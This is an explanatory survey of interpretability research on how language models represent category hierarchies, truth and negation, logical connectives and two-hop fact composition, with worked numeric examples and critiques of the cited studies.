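Suppose each member of two families is represented by two numbers. Ana is above Ben on both numbers, and Fay is above Gus on both, but every comparison between the families gives one higher number and one lower one, so those pairs have no ranking. This is called a partial order. Categories are also partially ordered, since robins are birds and birds are animals, but neither birds nor mammals include the other.

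### Animals, birds and robins

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) define a hierarchy by sets of words. "Bird" comes under "animal" if every word for a bird is also a word for an animal. They study the model's last step, which scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its output vector with the final hidden state.

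Their argument starts from what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to the hidden state should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't favour birds over mammals. It follows that the difference between the bird and mammal vectors is at right angles to the animal vector. They also prove that the difference between a concept's vector and its parent's vector is at right angles to the parent's:

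animal · (bird − animal) = 0

For example, the vector for "animal" might be (2, 0, 0), the vector for "bird" (2, 1, 0) and the vector for "robin" (2, 1, 1). Going from "animal" to "bird" adds (0, 1, 0), and going from "bird" to "robin" adds (0, 0, 1). Each addition is perpendicular to the vector it is added to. The table shows how much adding each concept's vector raises the scores of three words.

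| Word | Output vector | Adding "animal" | Adding "bird" | Adding "robin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| penguin | (2, 1, −5) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| dog | (2, −4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Adding "animal" raises all three words equally, and adding "bird" raises only the two birds.

Park and colleagues estimated such vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. They took the hierarchy from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Before comparing the vectors, they whitened the space, rescaling it so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. They found approximately the predicted right angles. In one intervention, a vector pointing from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by an average of 5.13. It changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by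 an average of only −0.06, although the effect varied between pairs of words.

### Right angles that need no meaning

The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these right angles are nearly inevitable. It reports similar results for emotions, where joy was at right angles to sadness instead of opposite to it, and for categories of random words. Even untrained output vectors gave the same result.

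Whitening pushes words towards right angles with one another, and in thousands of dimensions random vectors are already close to that. Suppose three unrelated words have vectors a, b and c, all of length one and at right angles. Call them a category and represent it by their average, m = (a + b + c)/3. Then

m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The word a therefore appears to be a proper child of a category that somebody has just made up. (The post uses the sum of the three vectors, for which this product isn't zero, but the argument works with the average.)

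Park and colleagues' controls partly address the objection. When they shuffled the word vectors, the right angles between parents and children remained, which confirms that overlapping word lists can produce them. They then estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a child's list no longer fell entirely within its parent's. With this change, only the real vectors kept their right angles. Sibling concepts, such as "bird" and "mammal", were also similar in the real data and close to unrelated after shuffling. Gemma's word vectors thus reflect the hierarchy, although right angles alone are poor evidence of it.

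### A hierarchy from words that appear together

This geometry could come from how often related words appear together. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near one another in text, and that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. This pattern is enough to produce a geometry that separates broad categories first and narrower ones later.

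Four words show how. Give each word a similarity of 4 with itself, 2 with the other word in its category and 1 with the words in the other category. The matrix of similarities then breaks into these orthogonal patterns, or eigenvectors:

| Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Strength | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Nothing |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | Plants from animals |
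| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Flowers from trees |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Birds from fish |

The split between plants and animals is stronger than the splits within each group, so an embedding with few dimensions keeps the broad split and loses the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove a general version of this result for regular trees. The predicted patterns appeared in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, an early method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. Vectors built only from Nava and Wyart's formula roughly reproduced the right angles that Park and colleagues reported.

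Their result makes the geometry weaker evidence for logic. "Robin" appears near "bird" exactly as often as "bird" appears near "robin", even though all robins are birds and most birds aren't robins. Co-occurrence can therefore produce the similarities without recording which category includes the other. Park and colleagues use WordNet lists to build their vectors, so the direction of inclusion comes at least partly from those lists. But a language model trains on more than counts of nearby words, so it could learn the direction from sentences such as "A robin is a bird".

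### Hierarchies inside the layers

Each output vector belongs to a single token and describes only the model's last step, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a similar arrangement across layers. The vector added to a parent category to get a child is nearly at right angles to the parent's vector, and the vectors added for sibling categories point partly in opposite directions.

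*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examines middle layers and names that span several tokens. Its method, linear hierarchical encoding, adapts the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues used for relations. For each level of a hierarchy, it fits a separate map from children to parents, such as cities to countries or countries to regions. Running a map backwards gives a vector for membership in each parent, such as "part of Japan".

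They tested four Llama and Qwen models on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, using only facts the model answered correctly. The test items came from branches not used to fit the maps. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors identified the right parent for 52% of research topics, 72% of organisms and 93% of organisations.

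They also subtracted one parent's vector from the hidden state and added another's, for example to make the model place an Indian city in Japan. In the same model, these edits made the new parent more likely than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. Maps fitted on one domain often still identified parents in another, but edits based on them were much less successful. Each domain seems to have its own directions, even though the hierarchies have similar shapes.

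### From "robin" to "animal"

This geometry doesn't guarantee that whatever counts as a bird also counts as an animal. In the worked example, the vector (0, 5, 0) has a dot product of 5 with "bird", as the robin does, but 0 with "animal", so it would count as a bird but not as an animal. If no actual word has such a vector, that is only because training has put the bird words where the animal words are.

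Unlike ranking, the right-angle test also isn't transitive. Take a third concept at (3, −1, 0). Subtracting "bird" from it leaves (1, −2, 0), which is at right angles to "bird", so the concept passes the test as a kind of bird. Subtracting "animal" leaves (1, −1, 0), whose dot product with "animal" is 2 rather than 0, so the concept fails the test as a kind of animal. This can't happen in Park and colleagues' theory, because the transitivity comes from their word lists, which are already nested.

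Sakata and colleagues' separate maps produced contradictions of this kind. For dolphins, the maps correctly predicted Cetacea, the group that includes whales, but then wrongly predicted fish. For the Chinese city of Leping, they predicted India and then Eastern Asia, which doesn't include India. These are errors in the researchers' readout of the hidden states, and the models had answered the underlying questions correctly. They show that recovering each level well doesn't make the levels consistent with one another. A stronger test would move a city from India to Japan and then check whether the model also moved it from Southern to Eastern Asia.

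All birds are animals, but some inherited properties, such as flight, have exceptions. Suppose a model computes "can fly" as the dot product of an animal's vector with (0, 1, 0). The robin and the penguin both score 1 because their vectors share the bird part, so the penguin wrongly inherits flight. Changing the direction to (0, 1, 0.2) gives the robin 1.2 and the penguin 0. A newly learned bird with the plain vector (2, 1, 0) still scores 1 and is classed as able to fly by default, which is a sensible guess because most birds can.

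A linear code can store defaults and exceptions together, but it treats both "is an animal" and "can fly" as scores that a word's own features can cancel. Nothing in the vectors marks "is an animal" as a rule without exceptions. Park and colleagues, Nava and Wyart, and Sakata and colleagues tested category membership, not whether members inherit a category's properties. To separate inheritance from similarity, researchers could teach a model an invented fact about all birds and then ask about penguins and bats. A model that follows category membership should apply the fact to penguins but not to bats, while one that relies on resemblance might extend it to bats because they also fly.

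## Do "not", "and" and "or" have consistent counterparts inside the model?

"Not", "and" and "or" can apply to statements or to concepts. "Penguins are birds and do not fly" joins two statements, one of them negated, but the same words can also define the concept "bird that does not fly". A connective has to work on truth values when it applies to statements and on sets of things when it applies to concepts. A model could handle one kind and not the other, and researchers have tested them separately.

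### Fitting a truth direction

For statements, researchers look for a truth direction, a vector w whose dot product with the hidden state separates true statements from false ones. They run the model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", record the hidden state at the full stop, and fit w to the known answers. The simplest method subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. Another is logistic regression, which adjusts w and a threshold c until this formula fits the answers as well as possible:

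P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h − c)))

The full stop matters because it gives true and false statements the same last token. When Vicidomini (2026) left it out in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the word vectors separated true statements from false ones slightly better than chance before any layer had processed them.

Write T(P) for w · h − c when the model has read statement P. A positive value means that the probe classes P as true. Logic then makes three demands:

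- T(not P) is negative when T(P) is positive, and positive when T(P) is negative.
- T(P and Q) is positive only if T(P) and T(Q) both are.
- T(P or Q) is positive if at least one of them is.

The same probe parameters, w and c, have to work for every connective. Fitting a new probe to each one would show that truth can be recovered, but not that the connectives act on it consistently.

### Why early probes failed on "not"

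Burns and others used negation to find a truth direction without labels. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), their method relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on labelled statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that they fail because hidden states carry two truth-related features.

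| Statement | Is it true? | Is it true without "not"? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

The two columns agree for the first two statements, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't learn to distinguish the two features. If it gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, the four scores are 3, −3, −1 and 1, and it gets both negations wrong.

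Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show this reversal. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means that false statements almost always score higher. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated ones.

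The balance between the two features changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both. At layer 7, the feature that ignores "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general feature for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general feature accounted for the larger share.

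Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-feature picture as describing a transitional stage in the model's processing. The sequence would make sense if the model first computed whether Paris is in France and applied "not" several layers later.

### Truth probes on eight Llama models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* whether the failures came from the probes or the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical symbols, and tested them on the statements' negations. A probe passed on a topic if its AUROC exceeded 0.5.

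| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. In those models, linear probes did about as well as a small neural network. On animal statements, the probes scored 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 with a random-weight version, so they weren't creating the truth direction themselves.

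However, an AUROC just above 0.5 is barely better than chance, so it is a very low threshold for a logical relation. Bao and colleagues also probed only one layer per model. For the two 8B models it was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two features evenly balanced. Probes a few layers deeper might have passed on more topics, so part of the apparent effect of capability could come from the choice of layer.

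For their other tests, Bao and colleagues trained the probes on affirmative and negated statements together. These probes transferred to trivia questions, which Llama-3.1-8B answered 20 times each, getting 55.3% of the answers right. The probe accepted about 80% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those were right, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were right. The probes also transferred to questions about a passage in the prompt, so one direction can partly separate right answers from wrong ones whether the knowledge is stored in the model's parameters or given in the prompt.

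This transfer has limits. *Correctness Is a Direction* cites work by Orgad and others in which probes transferred between similar tasks but not between very different ones. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable much later for arithmetic than for simple facts. It also became readable late for statements that required counting how many of five cities were in a country. With only two cities, it became readable as early as for a conjunction, apparently because the model could check both without counting.

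### A sum that passes for both "and" and "or"

In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues' probes, trained only on simple statements, beat chance on conjunctions and disjunctions for all six topics. But a probe can do this even if the model never combines the two truth values. For example, the hidden state at the full stop could contain a separate signal for each part, equal to 1 if the part is true and −1 if it is false, and the probe could add them.

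| P | Q | Sum | "P and Q" | "P or Q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 2 | True | True |
| True | False | 0 | False | True |
| False | True | 0 | False | True |
| False | False | −2 | False | False |

Every true conjunction gets a higher sum than every false conjunction, and the same holds for disjunctions. So the AUROC is 1 in both cases, even though the sum ignores the connective. "And" needs a higher threshold than "or", as it would with any two features, but AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

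A trace of Q alone would also pass easily. If the four combinations of truth values are equally common, ranking conjunctions by Q places the true one above two of the three false ones and ties it with the third, for an AUROC of 2.5/3, or 0.83. The AUROC for disjunctions is the same.

A better test would keep P true and Q false and change only "and" to "or". With w and c fixed, the score should go from negative to positive. Even if it does, the model might not have computed the result from the truth values it encodes for P and Q. To check that, researchers could change the encoded truth value of P where it first appears in the hidden states. If the model did use it, the encoded truth value of "P and Q" should change only when Q is true, and that of "P or Q" only when Q is false.

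The probes did better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for three of the topics, which a plain sum doesn't explain. Language models' answers show a similar gap. *OrLog* (2026) compared models that reasoned on their own with a system that passed the models' judgements to a logic program. The program improved precision by about 0.02 or less on "A and B" queries, but helped considerably on "A or B" queries, where the models often rejected suitable items because they didn't meet both conditions. In *JustLogic* (2025), adding "and" to deduction problems lowered six models' average accuracy by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error.

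"Or" should also give the same result whatever the order of its options. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined sentences that repeat an option, as its title does, and found that models were very sensitive to the order. The paper traced this to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next, so their output depends on how the words are arranged.

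A direction that met all three demands still might not represent truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats consistency as a requirement for attributing beliefs to a model, but notes that other properties also meet it, such as whether most Westerners believe the sentence. The probabilities that models give for a statement and its negation should also add up to 1, but they don't. For Qwen3.8-27B, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a violation of 0.293 when the probabilities were taken from the model's first output token, and 0.122 when the model stated them in words.

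### From one direction to a cone

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, propose that truth occupies a cone instead of a single direction. Take k vectors at right angles to one another, each of which affects whether the model treats a statement as true. The cone contains every mixture

v = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. If the proposal is right, every vector in the cone should have the same effect.

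The researchers asked models to judge simple statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", with "Yes" or "No". An algorithm then searched for vectors that changed "No" to "Yes" when added to the hidden states for a false statement, and "Yes" to "No" when removed from the hidden states for a true one. It also penalised vectors that changed responses to unrelated instructions. For each cone, they tested 64 random mixtures and measured how often the answer switched.

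| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Unlike most probe results, these are causal. But the algorithm selected vectors for their effect on the answer, which is how Sutter, Yao and colleagues obtained features that models don't normally use. A vector that favoured the word "Yes" regardless of truth would also meet that criterion. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish it from a truth vector, which should then make "No" more likely.

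A cone would also make consistency harder to achieve, because negation would have to reverse more than the one number it reverses with a single direction. With two directions, for example, a hidden state of (1, −1) lies on the true side of the first and the false side of the second, and "not" would have to reverse both numbers together. Yu and colleagues' experiments on simple statements don't test whether it does.

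### How models arrive at an answer after "not"

Truth probes examine whether a model represents a finished statement as true or false. Two studies from 2026 instead traced how "not" affects a model's prediction of the next word.

When a model recalls a fact, the subject and the relation each make the right answer more likely. "Not" can't do this, because it doesn't favour any particular answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a model might complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It could promote animals in general and suppress amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes animals such as mammals.

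One test used 162 questions, each written in four formats and paired with two candidate answers, one correct with "not" and the other correct without it. Six models scored the correct answer higher 92% to 97% of the time without "not", but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, when guessing would give 50%. Adding "not" still shifted the scores in the right direction in more than 95% of cases, so the models responded to the negation, but something else often outweighed its effect.

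Much of the interference came from attention in the middle and later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the rest of the prompt beyond a certain layer, accuracy on the negated questions rose to 64–69%. They picked the best layer for each model, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. In one model, accuracy on negated questions dropped sharply early in training and then partly recovered, which suggests that it learned the shortcut first.

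Zhou and colleagues then traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process negation.

1. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the last token of the negated phrase.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. In Llama, blocking this step around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy.
3. Later feed-forward layers promote words that fit this representation.

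The researchers converted the output of attention in the second step into a ranking of words. For "not gas" it promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promoted "America". Using another language model as a judge, they found that at least one of the ten most promoted words fitted the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples, and at least one of the ten most suppressed words was related to the negated concept in more than 30%. Both percentages are generous because a single match in any of nine layers was enough, but they support the view that construction is the main mechanism and suppression a weaker one.

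### The same answer with and without "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and let them answer freely. Their dataset has about 105,000 examples from six existing benchmarks. For questions that a model had answered correctly without "not", they measured how often the model gave the same answer after "not" was added.

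| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1% |

When the models did change their answer, the new answer was usually of the right type, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, even though knowing that Madrid is the capital should make Madrid easier to avoid.

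Yoon and colleagues examined four of the models and described three changes that "not" produces. Some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer, and others bring in more information about the type of answer required. Certain feed-forward neurons then promote a default answer of that type, such as Paris, which tends to be the same whatever the original answer was. The models were especially likely to fail when this default was the answer they had to avoid.

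In one head of Gemma 3-12B, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. The researchers therefore attribute failures to insufficient suppression, but their interventions suggest that promoting an alternative matters more than suppression. In cases where the model had repeated its answer, removing what the selected heads retrieved about that answer reduced repetition only from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the change in the selected neurons reduced repetition to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%.

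A model can appear to handle "not" without ruling out any answer. In one experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.8% on the benchmark used for training, but largely because the model gave a few stock answers. When a stock answer was also the original answer, the model did worse than before fine-tuning.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

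The studies emphasise different mechanisms, but they also asked different questions. Phrases like "not a gas" and "not in Asia" have familiar alternatives that a model can represent directly. "Not the capital of Spain" doesn't, since almost any other city fits. A model that defaults to a particular city could be using it as the closest available substitute for a constructed representation of the phrase.

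The two groups also measured suppression differently. Zhou and colleagues looked for words that attention pushed down. In Yoon and colleagues' account, attention mostly stops retrieving "Madrid", which removes support for the word without pushing it down, so Zhou and colleagues' count would miss this. In both accounts, "not" acts mainly through the words it modifies, and a strong association with the original answer can overwhelm it. Running both sets of questions and both measurements on one model would show how much disagreement remains.

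Neither mechanism is logical negation. "Solid" is one alternative to "gas", but liquids aren't gases either, so replacing "not gas" with "solid" would work for iron but not for water. Choosing a default alternative is even further from logical negation, because the choice doesn't depend on the negated term.

### Concepts as regions

For concepts, Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a geometric version of all these operations except "not". Each attribute m, such as "has feathers", has a direction dₘ and a threshold τₘ. The attribute holds for every vector on one side of the threshold, a region called a half-space. A concept is a set Y of attributes, and its region is where all their half-spaces overlap:

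R(Y) = all vectors v with v · dₘ ≥ τₘ for every m in Y

In the following example, each attribute has its own number and every threshold is 0.

| Animal | Has feathers | Hunts | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Duck | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Penguin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Otter | −1 | 1 | 1 |

"Feathered hunter" covers the eagle and the penguin, and "feathered swimmer" covers the duck and the penguin. Three relations between concepts follow from the regions.

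- **Inclusion:** Every feathered hunter lies in the region for "feathered", because adding an attribute can only shrink a region. Inclusion is therefore transitive, unlike the right-angle test for hierarchies.
- **Meet:** Combining the attributes of both concepts gives "feathered, hunts and swims", which covers only the penguin. This matches "and".
- **Join:** Keeping only the attributes they share gives "feathered", the narrowest concept that includes both.

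The join of "feathered hunter" and "feathered swimmer" can include more than "or" would. In this example, it includes the sparrow, which is feathered but neither hunts nor swims. "Not" fits the scheme poorly too. The animals that aren't feathered hunters are the duck, the sparrow and the otter, and no set of these attributes picks out exactly those three.

### Tests on WordNet

A set of concepts ordered in this way, with a meet and a join for every pair, is called a lattice. Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always produce one. But the proof relies only on a table of which items have which attributes, and random vectors with arbitrary thresholds would also produce such a table. Evidence that the model organizes concepts this way therefore has to come from checking whether the lattice matches real concepts.

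Xiong took concepts from five areas of WordNet and had GPT-4o choose attributes and decide which concepts had them. He then fitted a direction for each attribute and tested whether the directions identified the right concepts and whether the attribute profiles showed which concepts include which others. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B and are F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. The baseline uses simple averages of the vectors.

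| Area | Attributes | Attributes, baseline | Inclusion | Inclusion, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

The hidden states clearly contain information about attributes, and those attributes help predict inclusion. But the inclusion test didn't require one region to lie strictly inside another. It used a graded score that averages how strongly one concept shows the attributes of another, so robins can qualify as birds and birds as animals without robins qualifying as animals. The version Xiong tested therefore loses the transitivity that makes the geometry attractive.

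The evidence for meet ("and") and join ("or") is weaker. The joins look sensible, and the top words for dogs and wolves included "predator", "animal" and "canine". The meet of "eagle" and "falcon" should be empty, since no bird is both, but its top words included "hawk" and "osprey", which are similar birds. The top words for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" included "pony" and "stallion".

Xiong also ranked candidates for 200 pairs of concepts in each area that do share a narrower concept, and the method beat both an average of the two vectors and random scores. However, its formula for the meet takes the smaller of the two concepts' values for each attribute. Using 1 and −1 as in the animal table, "feathered hunter" has the profile (1, 1, −1) and "feathered swimmer" has (1, −1, 1). The smaller values are (1, −1, −1), which keeps only the feathers. By Xiong's definition that is the join,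 and the meet would need the larger values, (1, 1, 1). The two formulas appear to be swapped, so it is hard to tell which operation the rankings support.

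## Can a model combine two stored facts in a single pass?

A model that has learned "Ana is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Cleo" has the facts it needs to answer "Who is the child of Ana's child?" But the question doesn't mention Ben, so the model has to identify him before it can look up his child. This is a two-hop question, and Ben is the bridge entity, the unnamed item that joins the two facts. If the model first writes "Ana's child is Ben", it then only has to look up Ben's child. In latent reasoning, the model has to take both steps in one forward pass, without first writing Ben's name.

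Language models often answer both single questions correctly and still get the combined one wrong. Press and others called this the compositionality gap.

### Why the second fact can be out of reach

If a model stored "parent of" as one matrix, it could find a grandchild by applying that matrix twice. A standard transformer can't simply reuse a matrix, because each layer has its own weights and hidden states pass through the layers only once, in order.

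Imagine a model with a lower half and an upper half, each with its own lookup table made of outer products. All the people's vectors have length one and are at right angles. Suppose training has stored both facts in the lower table, L, and nothing in the upper table, U:

L = Ben ⊗ Ana + Cleo ⊗ Ben

The model can answer a single question about Ben, because L Ben = Cleo. For the two-hop question, the lower half finds L Ana = Ben, and the upper half then has to find Ben's child:

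U Ben = 0

The model stores the fact about Cleo, but only in layers that have already run by the time Ben's identity is available. To answer, the model needs a second copy of that fact, Cleo ⊗ Ben, in the upper table. If the two halves shared weights, one copy would be enough, because L (L Ana) = Cleo.

### Long training on two-hop examples

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) arrived at this explanation in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by training eight-layer transformers from scratch. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each. The training data stated all 40,000 facts individually. It also included two-hop examples, which used only 95% of the facts (the "chained" facts). The model saw the other 5% (the "isolated" facts) only on their own.

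After about 14,000 steps, the model had fitted over 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions about chained facts had never exceeded 9.2%. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on those questions approached 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on two-hop questions about isolated facts did not improve even after 2 million steps.

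The researchers explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. A model that memorises every answer must store the 40,000 single facts plus 273,600 two-hop facts, or 7.2 two-hop facts for each single fact used in a chain. A model that chains facts needs at most two copies of the 40,000. The model memorises answers first, but pressures such as weight decay then favour the smaller solution. Stronger weight decay and a higher ratio of two-hop examples to single facts both sped up the change. With 18 two-hop examples per single fact, the model answered 96.7% of new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made little difference.

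To trace the computation, Wang and colleagues converted hidden states into rankings of tokens and swapped individual states between runs. For an input such as "Ana, child, child", the lower layers retrieve Ben, the bridge entity, and layer 5 represents him at the first "child" token. The upper layers combine that state with the second relation to retrieve Cleo. Layer 5 contained the bridge entity before the model could answer new questions. The effect of that state on the answer grew during the long training, so the second step developed last.

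Layer 5 also held the right bridge entity when the facts were isolated. But no training example had required those facts in the upper layers, so the model had stored them only in the lower ones.

Comparisons turned out differently. The researchers gave each of 1,000 entities a value for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a model to compare pairs of entities. After long training, it could also compare entities whose values it had seen only as individual facts, not in comparisons. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can retrieve both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers, using only one stored copy of each fact.

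Pretrained language models seem to have the same difficulty. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) cites experiments by Biran and others, who found that such models identify the bridge entity in early layers. When the researchers copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, the models correctly answered up to 66% of the questions they had failed. Copying the state back let it pass again through layers that may have held the second fact.

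### Only the second fact has to be familiar in a chain

If the upper layers are the problem, a model should handle an isolated fact in the first step but not in the second. In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that models first memorise, then generalise to new combinations of familiar kinds, and eventually handle some questions that mix the two kinds of fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Wang and colleagues' setup to test all four combinations of the two kinds of fact across the two steps.

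| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Chained | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Chained | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

To use an isolated fact as the first step, the model has to represent Ben the same way whichever fact leads to him. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing layer 5's state for the bridge entity with the state from a different fact with the same answer. For example, the state for Ben as Ana's child might replace the state for Ben as Dara's teacher. Early in training, the model rarely gave the right answer after such a swap. Later it did, first with states from chained facts and then with those from isolated ones. Each improvement coincided with better accuracy on the matching type of question.

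Zhang and colleagues argue that the upper layers learn very little about retrieval from single facts. When the model reads "Ben, child", the lower layers retrieve the answer, Cleo, by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn her vector into an output. A linear map reproduced this last step almost perfectly for single facts but did much worse for two-hop questions.

The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplying each entity and relation as a hidden state instead of a token. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had previously got wrong. This fits their account, but it fits Wang and colleagues' equally well, because the extra training could also have stored the missing facts in the upper layers.

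The looped transformer in the last column of the table runs the same four layers twice. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 and the vector for its own token at layer 1 was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model. The looped model's second pass could therefore process the bridge entity much like a name in the input. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, looped models correctly answered 74% to 79% of the questions in which only the second fact was isolated, and 62% to 66% of those in which both were.

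Wang and colleagues had also found that sharing weights across layers let a model combine isolated facts. According to The Decoder's *Transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning*, the model learned to do this more slowly than it learned to combine chained facts.

### People the model never met in a chain

These experiments used artificial symbols. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit with English sentences. The researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models on them from scratch. The training text included single facts about everyone but two-hop statements about only one group. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of that group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on people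 outside the group.

Some two-hop statements named the bridge entity, as in "Ana's friend Ben was born in May", and others left it out, as in "Ana's friend was born in May". The researchers wrote the statements either as sentences or as bare triples.

| Extra training text about the first group | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% |
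| Two-hop sentences with the bridge named | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences without the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Two-hop triples without the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences and triples, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% |

The model in the first row recalled 97% of the single facts about both groups, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its failure. The model in the last row recalled 82% of the single facts about unexposed people and still couldn't combine them. Three-hop accuracy was no higher than 2% for either group. Models with up to 774 million parameters also failed on the unexposed people when pretraining included no two-hop text.

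The 76% is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the model may have remembered some of the answers. The questions were new at the fine-tuning stage, but the same people had already appeared in two-hop text. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

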